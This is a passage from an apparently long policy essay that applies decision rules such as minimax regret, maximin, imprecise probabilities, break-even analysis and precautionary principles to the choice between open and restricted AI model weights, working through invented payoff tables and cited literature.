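Minimax regret depends on the gap between the options in each world, not on how terrible that world is. Suppose a pandemic would be bad enough to lower both options' scores in M by another 500 points, to −490 for Open and −450 for Restricted. Open's regret is still 40, and it still wins. A safety advocate therefore has to show that restriction would prevent much of the harm from misuse, and an open-access advocate has to show that open models would prevent much of the harm from tyranny. Whether a dictatorship is worse than extinction can decide the choice under maximin, but it matters under minimax regret only if it changes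 those gaps.

Amodei's fourth state, in which an authoritarian government dominates and both options score 5, produced a tie under maximin. Both options have zero regret in that state, so their largest regrets are still 40 for Open and 70 for Restricted, and minimax regret favours Open. If Restricted scored 6 there instead of 5, maximin would choose it because of that one point, while minimax regret would still favour Open.

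Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count this as one of the rule's main attractions for infrastructure planners. They also compared decision rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.329. Minimising the average cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would have given 0.325, so the regret rule came close to that without using any probabilities.

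Savage's complaint about evidence also applies to the four-state table. Suppose a perfect test reveals to developers whether M is the true state, but using it lowers every payoff by 1 point. They would restrict in M and release otherwise, for payoffs of 99, 49, 89 and 4. The worst of these is below the 5 that Open and Restricted guarantee, so a follower of maximin would reject the test. A follower of minimax regret would use it, because its largest regret is only 1.

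In return, the rule requires more from the payoffs, because the chooser has to put two very different losses on one scale to judge that 70 points lost in C outweigh 40 lost in M. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, acknowledges that regret has no obvious concrete meaning, but suggests reading the largest regret as the most that a policymaker might have to pay in compensation. That makes sense for a badly chosen job-training scheme, but nobody can compensate people who died in a pandemic, and the rulers of an entrenched regime are unlikely to compensate their subjects.

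### What Manski recommends, and for what

Much of the modern work on regret in public policy follows the economist Charles Manski. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers how governments should act when the evidence fits several theories. He argues that they can act without settling on one theory. They can list the states that the evidence allows and use a rule such as minimax regret, which measures how much the chooser loses by not knowing which state is true. He calls the resulting choice reasonable rather than optimal.

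His main examples are medicine and climate policy. A doctor who treats a patient aggressively may cause needless side effects, and one who only monitors the patient may let a disease develop. Medical researchers usually hold the chance of one error at 5 per cent and accept 10 to 20 per cent for the other, without considering how much damage each would do. A regret calculation treats both errors the same way, multiplying the chance of each by the loss it causes.

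A regulator could apply minimax regret to testing AI models. Suppose a test passes 10 per cent of dangerous models and fails 20 per cent of harmless ones, and developers release whatever passes. With the example's payoffs, the average regret is 4 in M, 8 in N and 14 in C, so the largest is 14. If Open's payoff in M were −310, the average regret in M would rise to 36, and a stricter test might be worth the extra false alarms.

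Manski does not apply the rule this way, and the paper gives no advice on open weights or any other AI policy. It mentions AI only in a passage on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory. Some AI researchers endorse that advice, but Manski sees no clear reason to base policy on it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) is about what AI can do, not who should have it. Dominitz and Manski doubt that systems built on current machine learning will handle missing data better than people do, such as the views of the 98 per cent or more of Americans who do not respond to an election pollster. They find minimax regret appealing because an option's largest regret measures how far it could fall short of the best choice, but they do not consider it more intelligent than maximin or expected value. In their view, a chooser shows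 intelligence by drawing up a realistic list of possible states of the world, without assuming away real possibilities or ignoring credible evidence.

In the example, the result depends heavily on that list. If someone rules out misuse, only N and C remain, and Open is better in both. If someone rules out abuse of power, N and M remain, and each option's largest regret is 40, so the rule doesn't choose between them. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Manski wants researchers to settle the list of states and society to settle the payoffs. He doesn't say in either of his papers whether M or C belongs on the list for AI.

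His work also suggests a compromise. When a health planner can divide patients between two treatments, minimax regret recommends doing so. Applying the formula to the example would mean restricting 40/(40 + 70), or about 36 per cent, of models and releasing the rest, which would cut the largest regret to about 25. However, the formula assumes that one patient's treatment has no effect on another patient. Open weights break that assumption because a single dangerous release gives the capability to everyone, so keeping 36 per cent of models closed achieves little if attackers can use one of the others.

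### The mistake of needless controls

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contains an open-access argument that fits this rule, although they do not present it as minimax regret. They regard AI as "normal technology", which may transform society as electricity did but over decades and with people still in control. They argue that drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal. Their argument compares policies within a single state of the world, as regret does.

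They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, including bans on open weights. They argue that such limits would reduce competition and make many products depend on the same few models. One flaw could then expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the leading companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. The limits could also fail if someone leaked a model's weights. In the table, these harms raise Restricted's regret in N and C.

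AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes a milder version of the mistake, in which users and businesses come to rely on a few firms for paywalled services. This loss occurs mainly in N, and on its own it favours Open only if it is larger than what restriction would save in M.

Narayanan and Kapoor do count part of the opposite mistake. They concede that promoting open models could "risk unleashing" a superintelligence that nobody controls, and they consider the conflict between the two kinds of defence inescapable. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and to be ready to change course. (They also recommend some "no regret" policies, but by this they mean measures that help whatever happens, which is a different idea.)

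Minimax regret requires comparing the sizes of the two mistakes, which they do not do. They also describe their forecast as a median outcome and catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative danger, so their case may rest partly on likelihood. They argue that existing defences against biological weapons, such as control of dangerous materials, will work just as well against attackers who use AI, which implies a small regret for Open in M. If they are wrong about this, their readiness to change course will not help much, because nobody can recall published weights.

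### The mistake of a dangerous release

Safety advocates can use the same comparison to argue the opposite, though this argument is also a reconstruction. If developers hold back a harmless model, people lose its benefits only until it is released, whereas the deaths from releasing a model that enables mass attacks are permanent. Amodei points out that an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years, which is a reason to expect a large regret in M.

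*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) says that governments are promoting open models while leaving their significant risks largely unaddressed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models. A review that covered them could help show how large the regret in M would be for a particular model.

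Climate research shows how this kind of argument can succeed. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and economy from published parts. They found the best emissions policy for each model, then tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest worst regret reaches full decarbonisation by 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, treating all the models as equally likely, reaches it nearly thirty years later.

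The difference arises because one mistake is much worse than the other. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Nobody has shown a similar imbalance for AI, where both mistakes could have lasting effects. Cutting emissions too quickly mostly wastes money, but restricting AI too tightly could, in the worst case, permanently entrench a small group of rulers.

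Some safety advocates do count the benefits that restriction would forgo. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with developers opening up models as far as rigorous assessment shows to be safe. Both this proposal and Amodei's support for open models without dangerous capabilities take account of Restricted's regret in N.

The regret in C is easier to overlook. Amodei's greatest fear, an authoritarian state, adds no regret to either option. If a reader adopts his concerns but leaves out abuse by the controllers of a restricted technology, only N and M affect the choice, and the options tie with a maximum regret of 40. Any further harm from misuse then favours restriction. When C is included, minimax regret favours restriction only if Open's payoff in M falls from 10 to below −20.

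The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecoms and the internet, set out the risks and benefits of open weights side by side in a 2024 report. It found that models were changing too quickly for it to draw a conclusion by extrapolating from current ones.

### An option that nobody chooses

So far the list has had only two options. Now add a third, Ban, under which governments forbid anyone to build or use models this powerful. It scores 30 in N because people lose most of the benefits of AI, 95 in M because it prevents nearly all AI-assisted attacks, and 15 in C because its enforcers gain sweeping powers. The regrets become:

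| Option | N | M | C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Restricted | 40 | 45 | 70 | 70 |
| Ban | 70 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Adding Ban moves the choice from Open to Restricted, even though nobody chooses Ban and the payoffs of the other two options don't change. Ban raises the best payoff available in M from 50 to 95, so Open's regret there rises from 40 to 85.

Ban wins when the options are compared two at a time. Its worst regret is 75 against Open's 85, and 30 against Restricted's 45. Between Open and Restricted, Open wins with a worst regret of 40 against 70. From the same facts, a legislature could therefore choose Open if it considers only the original pair of Open and Restricted, Ban if it votes on the options in pairs, or Restricted if it considers all three together, even though Restricted loses to each of the others separately. Anderson and Zachary show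 that in other cases the pairwise comparisons form a cycle and produce no winner.

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on a third that is rejected. Most people expect the choice not to depend on the third option, a condition that theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes minimax regret's violation of this condition as well known. Maximin and expected value satisfy the condition because each option's score depends only on its own payoffs.

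Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, does not consider the violation a sound reason to dismiss the rule. One argument for his view is that a government faces only one list of options, and it can care about the results of that choice without caring whether it would choose consistently from lists it will never face. If a ban really were possible and would save far more lives than open release, then failing to choose it does real harm, and it would be strange to ignore that harm.

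Another defence is that adding an option can give information about the others. A diner who sees frogs' legs on a menu may infer that the kitchen is good and sensibly order the steak instead of the chicken. This defence doesn't apply here, because we learn nothing new about the payoffs of Open and Restricted when Ban is added.

Adding an option to the list can change the choice between the others only if that option is strictly the best in some state, because regret depends only on the best payoff in each state. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, this rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product because the shop displays a clearly worse version beside it. Ban affects the choice only because it scores 95 in M. If it scored below 80 there, Open would win. Between 80 and 125, Restricted would win, and above 125, Ban would.

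Ban's score of 95 in M is questionable, however. Ban deprives people of AI's benefits in M just as it does in N, where it scores only 30. A critic could reasonably give it 30 in M as well. That is below Restricted's 50, so including Ban would then have no effect on the choice. The narrower prohibition that companies opposed in their July letter would also have no effect if Amodei is right that it would not stop attackers, because it would then score no better than Restricted in M.

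### Who draws up the list

Anderson and Zachary prove that people can exploit this weakness. If an option is the single best in some state, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another option that is far better than anything else in that state and terrible in all the others. Ban is roughly such an addition for Restricted, which is the better of the original two options in M.

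Open-access advocates could do the same. Suppose they propose Mandate, under which governments order every developer to publish its weights, and score it at 60 in N, 0 in M and 110 in C. The 110 is as generous as Ban's 95. The largest regrets change as follows:

| Options on the list | Open | Restricted | Ban | Mandate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and Restricted | 40 | 70 | – | – | Open |
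| The same plus Ban | 85 | 70 | 75 | – | Restricted |
| The same plus Ban and Mandate | 85 | 90 | 95 | 95 | Open |

The problem could arise in practice, because Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start. In one of their invented examples, a planner considers three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs are independent. The planner builds only Y when all three are available, but builds both X and Y when Z is unavailable. A firm that wanted to build X would therefore gain by keeping Z off the list, even though the planner would not have built Z anyway.

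They point to a variation that is harder to manipulate, which measures regret against the median option in each state instead of the best. A single invented option, however extreme, cannot move the median far. But this doesn't solve the problem in the AI example. Adding Ban still shifts the choice from Open to Restricted, even if Ban scores only 30 in M, which is too low to affect ordinary regret.

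For Manski, the political, economic and physical environment determines which options are feasible. In AI policy, that environment includes the advocates. A campaigner who compares open release with a worldwide ban makes open release look like a bigger mistake, provided the audience believes the ban would work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would not, because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and controls would require unprecedented international cooperation. If they are right, Ban doesn't belong on the list and Open wins the original comparison, so whether a ban is feasible determines the choice between the other two policies.

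Leaving out a good option can matter as much as adding an extreme one. The Targeted option from the discussion of maximin, with payoffs of 95, 80 and 85, resembles the tiers in *Beyond the Binary*. Its largest regret is 5 alongside Open and Restricted, 15 when Ban is added and 25 when Mandate is added too, so it wins on all three lists. People who are asked only whether models should be open or closed will never consider it. Its wins depend on the payoff of 80 in M, which assumes that tests catch the dangerous models. If the tests miss them and Targeted scores 10 in M, as Open does, Targeted and Open tie for first with a largest regret of 40 when Restricted is the only other option. Restricted wins when Ban is added, and Open and Targeted tie for first again, at 85, when Mandate is added too.

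## Ranges of probability: between ignorance and a single estimate

Maximin and minimax regret do not use probabilities, but people who cannot give a single probability for a danger can often rule out many values. A regulator might be confident that the chance of M, the state in which misuse is real, lies between 10 and 60 per cent, but have no view about where in that range it falls. In this situation, called bounded uncertainty, the chooser knows the limits of a probability but not how likely each value between them is. Bounded uncertainty is close to complete ignorance when the range is very wide and close to ordinary risk when it is very narrow.

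Theorists describe such a chooser with a set of probability assignments, each of which gives every state a probability, such as 50 per cent for N, 30 for M and 20 for C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. If all the members favour the same option, the chooser can take it. Theorists disagree about what to do when the members favour different options.

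### Judging options by their lowest expected value

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analysed a cautious answer. The chooser works out each option's expected value under every probability in the set, P, and takes the option whose lowest expected value is highest:

score(a) = min over p in P of [sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s)]

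Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person wins $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because anyone who thought red unlikely there should prefer to bet on black from that urn. A set of probabilities explains it if people judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the share of red in the second urn could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet on either colour from that urn has a lowest expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

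Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who finds two options equally good must find a random mixture of them at least as good. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the second urn holds. The proof does not determine which probabilities a government should put in the set.

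If the set contains a single probability, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. If it contains every possible probability, the rule becomes maximin, because the lowest expected value then comes from treating the option's worst state as certain.

In the example, suppose that m, the probability of M, lies between 0.1 and 0.6, and c, the probability of C, between 0.05 and 0.3. The expected values are still 100 − 90m − 10c for Open and 60 − 10m − 40c for Restricted. Both fall as either danger becomes likelier, so both are lowest when m is 0.6 and c is 0.3:

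Open: 100 − 54 − 3 = 43

Restricted: 60 − 6 − 12 = 42

Open wins by one point, but small changes to the limits reverse the result:

| Range for m | Range for c | Open's lowest expected value | Restricted's lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 43 | 42 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 34 | 41 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 44 | 46 |

Whoever decides which estimates are credible can therefore decide the result. A safety advocate can win by adding one estimate of 0.7 for misuse to the list, or by removing the highest estimates for abuse of power. An open-access advocate has to do the reverse. The lower limits don't affect the result, so evidence that misuse might be very unlikely doesn't change it unless that evidence also rules out the high estimates.

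A chooser who tries to avoid this dispute by admitting every value of m from 0 to 1 can never learn anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Suppose a test gives a result that is three times as likely if M is true as if it is false. Someone who started at 0.1 should move to 0.25, and someone who started at 0.6 should move to about 0.82. But 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1, so the full range still runs from 0 to 1, and the safety testing that Amodei wants could never narrow it.

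### Break-even analysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012. His paper *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) recommends break-even analysis for officials who cannot put a figure on a rule's benefits. They ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. A range is often enough to judge whether the benefits are that large. If a rule costs $200 million a year and its benefits are worth at least that much, officials can go ahead without a more precise estimate.

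Where officials have no such limits, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with one that already has an official value, such as a statistical life, which American agencies then valued at $9 million. If that isn't possible, he suggests stating the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile. On most reasonable assumptions, the measurable benefits of a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars fell at least $200 million short of its costs. The Department of Transportation defended the rule partly by pointing to young children and to the anguish of parents who run over their own child. With break-even analysis, the department would have had to ask whether these considerations were worth the $200 million shortfall.

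In the example, with c between 0.05 and 0.3, the value of m at which Open and Restricted break even is between about 0.52 and 0.61. The range for m, 0.1 to 0.6, extends past 0.52, so break-even analysis narrows the dispute but does not settle the choice. The parties no longer need to argue over whether m is 0.1 or 0.4, only over whether it could be more than about 0.5.

If misuse scores −310 instead of 10, the break-even value falls to between 0.10 and 0.12, and the low estimates become the ones worth arguing about. Both sides can use the method to challenge each other. Open-access advocates can ask how likely mass harm would have to be to justify a restriction, and safety advocates can ask a developer how unlikely it would have to be to justify a release.

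In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably set limits on it. American agencies did badly at foreseeing that terrorists might use jet planes as weapons, or that deep-water oil rigs might have massive blowouts. People in close-knit organisations tend to reinforce one another's views, and officials who have approved many similar projects without an accident start to ignore small risks. An agency that had seen a dozen open releases pass without harm might therefore set its upper limit for m too low. A security agency might also set its upper limit for c too low, because it would have to imagine itself or its partners as the abusers.

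Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point, because a small chance of exceeding it by a huge margin can matter more. One remedy is to survey a broad pool of outside experts, which makes groupthink less likely.

### Weighing the best estimate against the worst

*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood regulators may be unable to quantify. The 2003 guidance then in effect called for American agencies to present several scenarios in such cases, but did not explain how to construct them or use the results. Farber proposed new guidance with a standard framework, adapted from the rules for environmental impact statements. It would direct agencies to formal decision methods, and agencies would be expected to explain which one they used and why.

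Farber does not think any one method suits every problem, but sees several advantages in α-maxmin. This rule works like Hurwicz's, but it uses an option's lowest and highest expected values instead of its worst and best payoffs, with a weight of α on the lowest. Suppose one model of a policy predicts $1 billion of harm, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. With α at 0.7, an official would give the $10 billion estimate a weight of 0.7 and the $1 billion estimate a weight of 0.3, and so treat the harm as $7.3 billion.

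The official has to decide what the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider are, and how pessimistic the government should be in balancing them. Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand these questions, and that the value judgements stay with the officials who should make them.

In the example, α-maxmin makes the upper limit for misuse less decisive. When that limit is 0.7, Open's expected value runs from 34 to 90.5 and Restricted's from 41 to 57, so Restricted wins only if α is above about 0.83. Open-access advocates can therefore accept a high upper estimate and still win, as long as people also give weight to the low one. This no longer works if misuse is catastrophic. With M scored at −310 and the original limits, Open runs from −149 to 58.5 and Restricted from 42 to 57, so any α above about 0.01 favours restriction.

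Farber also describes a version that adds a third element, the expected value of the better-understood outcomes. This version might suit AI misuse, where there is far more data on ordinary cybercrime than on engineered pandemics.

### Levi's rule: more than one permissible choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people should sometimes admit that probabilities do not settle a choice. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) calls an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set, and rejects all other options.

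With the original ranges, neither Open nor Restricted is ruled out. When c is 0.05, Open scores 90.5 and Restricted 57 if m is 0.1, but Open scores 45.5 and Restricted 52 if m is 0.6. A government could choose either without a mistake in reasoning. That doesn't mean the two are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but Open could gain a point in every state and Restricted would still be best under some of the probabilities.

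Levi lets the chooser apply a second test to the remaining options, such as picking the one with the highest minimum expected value, which would favour Open by 43 to 42. He does not require this test, and he thinks using it expresses the chooser's values rather than a belief that the most pessimistic probabilities are correct.

The two rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose the parties agree that exactly one of the two dangers is real, and that the chance that it is misuse is between 25 and 75 per cent. Open's lowest expected value is then 30 and Restricted's is 27.5. Suppose also that a third option, Licensed, lets developers share weights only with vetted organisations and scores 35 in both M and C. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule picks Licensed, whose lowest expected value is 35. Levi's rule forbids it, because at every probability in the range either Open or Restricted has an expected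 value of at least 39.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows the same split with a set of bets. It also describes a third rule, maximality, which rejects an option only if one particular rival beats it under every probability in the range. Maximality would permit all three AI policies, since neither Open nor Restricted beats Licensed throughout the range.

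Levi would object that Licensed isn't the best policy under any opinion the government takes seriously. A supporter of this compromise can reply that the government doesn't know which of the other two policies is better, and that a wrong guess could lose more than the few points Licensed gives up.

A cautious chooser can also go wrong by judging policies one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the opposite. Each bet's lowest expected value is negative, so someone who judges each bet only by that value refuses both, although together they guarantee a gain of 5. Access policies may combine in the same way. Limiting open weights might reduce misuse but make abuse of power easier, while strict oversight of the companies that keep the weights might have the opposite effects. Levi answers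 that a chooser who expects to face both decisions should consider them together.

### What to do when experts disagree

Much of the uncertainty about m and c comes from disagreement between people who are each fairly sure of their own view. Sunstein points out that some officials may trust a set of studies that others reject, so the government as a whole can agree only on a range. In 2010, for example, American officials valued the damage from carbon emissions at about $23, within a range of $6 to $66.

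A government can keep the whole range, average the estimates, or exclude the outliers. Consider two invented panels of five experts. The first agrees that c is 0.2 but gives m as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The second agrees that m is 0.55 but gives c as 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.3. With the original payoffs, the results are:

| Treatment | Panel split over misuse | Panel split over abuse of power |
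|---|---|---|
| Keep the range and use the lowest expected value | Restricted, 45 to 35 | Open, 47.5 to 42.5 |
| Average the estimates | Open, 67.4 to 48.6 | Restricted, 50.5 to 49.5 |
| Drop the highest estimate, then use the lowest expected value | Open, 62 to 48 | Restricted, 51.3 to 49.7 |

Keeping the full range of expert estimates makes the most worried expert's estimate decisive. This helps safety advocates when experts disagree about misuse, and open-access advocates when they disagree about abuse of concentrated power. Each side therefore has a reason to defend the most worried expert on the risk it emphasizes and to dismiss the most worried expert on the other risk as an outlier.

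Averaging gives everyone some influence, but the result also depends on the payoffs. If misuse scores −310, the first panel's average of 0.34 is far above the break-even point of 0.115, and Restricted wins easily. Averaging also turns the set back into a single probability, which hides the disagreement. An average may summarise opinions well when they are what Levi calls imprecise, meaning that the experts have a definite opinion but can't state it exactly. Levi calls probabilities indeterminate when experts think the evidence doesn't support any one number, and averaging the ends of their range then attributes to them an opinion they reject.

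Excluding outliers is easier to defend if they fit the evidence poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions proposals to drop members of the committee whose opinions made the observed evidence look extremely unlikely, though nobody has worked out the details. But an unusual estimate can pass that test, and new dangers have produced little evidence to test anyone against. If the two medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, were estimates of m instead of extinction, they would fall on either side of the threshold of about 1 per cent that applies when misuse scores −3,910, so excluding either group would decide the choice.

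*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce estimates that depend less on who makes them. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters working independently estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given a specific street corner and wind speed.

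The proposal addresses Farber's worry that agencies overlook disasters they have never seen. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to restrain both complacency and overreaction. But it would probably work better for m than for c. Underwriters have experience pricing damaged buildings, lost business and medical bills, but have no comparable way to price the loss of political freedom. A government that hoped to control the technology would also have little interest in commissioning the stories about itself.

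## Precautionary principles and the burden of proof

When experts disagree about how likely a danger is, opponents of restrictions often ask for proof before the government acts. Precautionary principles are a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. Supporters point to the harm caused by past delays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while scientists had no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

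In the economist Alan Randall's general form of the precautionary principle, if the evidence of a danger is stronger than E and the danger is more serious than T, people should respond with a remedy stronger than R. Most disagreements about precaution and AI concern one of these three thresholds. A rule that bans open weights if mass misuse is conceivable sets E very low and R very high. A rule that requires a safety test if a model might help someone make a pathogen can have the same T with a much milder R. A person can consistently accept the second rule and reject the first, so being for or against "the" precautionary principle means little.

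### From Rio to catastrophe

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on the environment adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, so a government that refuses to restrict open weights because restriction would give a few companies too much power still complies.

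Critics call this version trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks it has more force. He reads it as barring governments from using any decision method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Officials break this rule if they insist on a full cost-benefit calculation, find that nobody can supply the probabilities, and therefore do nothing about AI misuse or the abuse of concentrated power.

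A stronger version came from the 1998 Wingspread conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. They wanted precautionary measures even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. They also wanted the people affected to take part in the decision, and all the alternatives to be compared, including doing nothing. Under this version, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before publishing its weights. Opponents sometimes take this to mean proof beyond all doubt, which nobody could give for any technology, but supporters usually mean proof to an agreed standard.

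Other versions of the precautionary principle apply only to catastrophes and require action even when their likelihood is unknown. These versions appeal to some people who reject precaution in general. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, notes that Cass Sunstein, one of the principle's main critics, has proposed several such rules, some stricter than others.

### Gardiner's realistic threats

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a catastrophe rule in 2006 that builds on maximin. In his example, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner recommends maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count. He thinks the rule applies to buying insurance and acting against climate change.

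The dispute over AI access satisfies Rawls's conditions only in part, because both options could end in disaster. Gardiner adds that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm, and according to Hopster, all scholars of the subject seem to accept this requirement. The harm need not be probable, however. The philosopher David Resnik argues that a threat can be plausible because it fits established science or resembles past events, even if people think it will almost certainly never happen.

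Both dangers easily pass such a test in their milder forms. Criminals already use software to attack hospitals and companies, and rulers have often abused power. The test matters more for the extreme forms, because it determines the worst case the chooser must consider. Suppose a panel accepts an engineered pandemic as realistic but dismisses a lasting AI dictatorship, and so raises Restricted's payoff in C from 20 to 45. Maximin then favours Restricted by 45 to 10. If the panel instead dismisses the pandemic and raises Open's payoff in M from 10 to 45, maximin favours Open by 45 to 20.

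Philosophers also dispute whether maximin is the right basis for precaution. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and a government could add iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die either way. If the lake's death scores −12 and the harm to animals −5, the worst result is −17 with iron and −12 without it, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret recommends adding the iron, because the largest possible regret is 5 for adding it and 7 for doing nothing. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a basis for precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits. In the AI example, maximin likewise recommends Restricted and minimax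 regret recommends Open, and supporters of either could call their choice precautionary.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures what people mean by precaution, even in the standard environmental cases, and argues that several different navigation practices match it better. Steel also objects that maximin is plausible only where it is trivial. Many rules agree in Gardiner's easy cases, so those cases don't show which rule to follow in hard ones.

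### Bengio's case for caution

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts that there is no consensus about extreme risks such as human extinction. He argues that the absence of clear evidence against these risks is enough to require caution and further study, and that even the "tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe is unacceptable. His main concern is an AI system that pursues harmful goals, either because humans have lost control of it or because someone such as a terrorist wants it to. His argument can be read as a precautionary principle with a catastrophic threat (T) and a very low standard of evidence (E), though this reading is a reconstruction.

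He also writes that licensing and limits on open-source distribution could harm democracy by concentrating power. If only a few laboratories are allowed to work with the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories may become dangerously powerful. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones as two separate catastrophic risks. A rule that tolerates no chance of catastrophe, however small, would then forbid both Open and Restricted.

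Bengio proposes changing the options by creating a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies to develop defences against dangerous AI. Governments would provide most of the money, but the rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. If democracy collapsed in one country, the others would still have comparable AI. The laboratories would share their work with one another but keep much of it secret from the public. In the table, this arrangement would raise Restricted's payoff in C without giving attackers the weights, as long as governments did not take over the laboratories.

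Private restriction has come sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the company alone decided who got it, and that businesses and governments outside the first group were begging for access to protect their own systems. Bengio objected to private individuals deciding the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he also credits open-weight models with speeding up safety research, including his own group's, and with helping share power.

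Other safety advocates propose reversing the burden of proof for particular models, as *Beyond the Binary* does with its tiers of release. The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google, advised against open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible".

### What happens when the tests are inconclusive

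Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that developers alone currently decide whether to release their open-weight models, without shared standards. A safety advocate who asks for proof of safety wants to replace this default with another.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose developers finish 100 models, 10 dangerous and 90 harmless. Tests identify 4 of the dangerous models and clear 50 of the harmless ones. The tests are inconclusive for the other 46, of which 6 are dangerous and 40 are harmless.

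| Default | Dangerous models released | Harmless models withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless shown to be dangerous | 6 | 0 |
| Withhold until shown to be safe | 0 | 40 |

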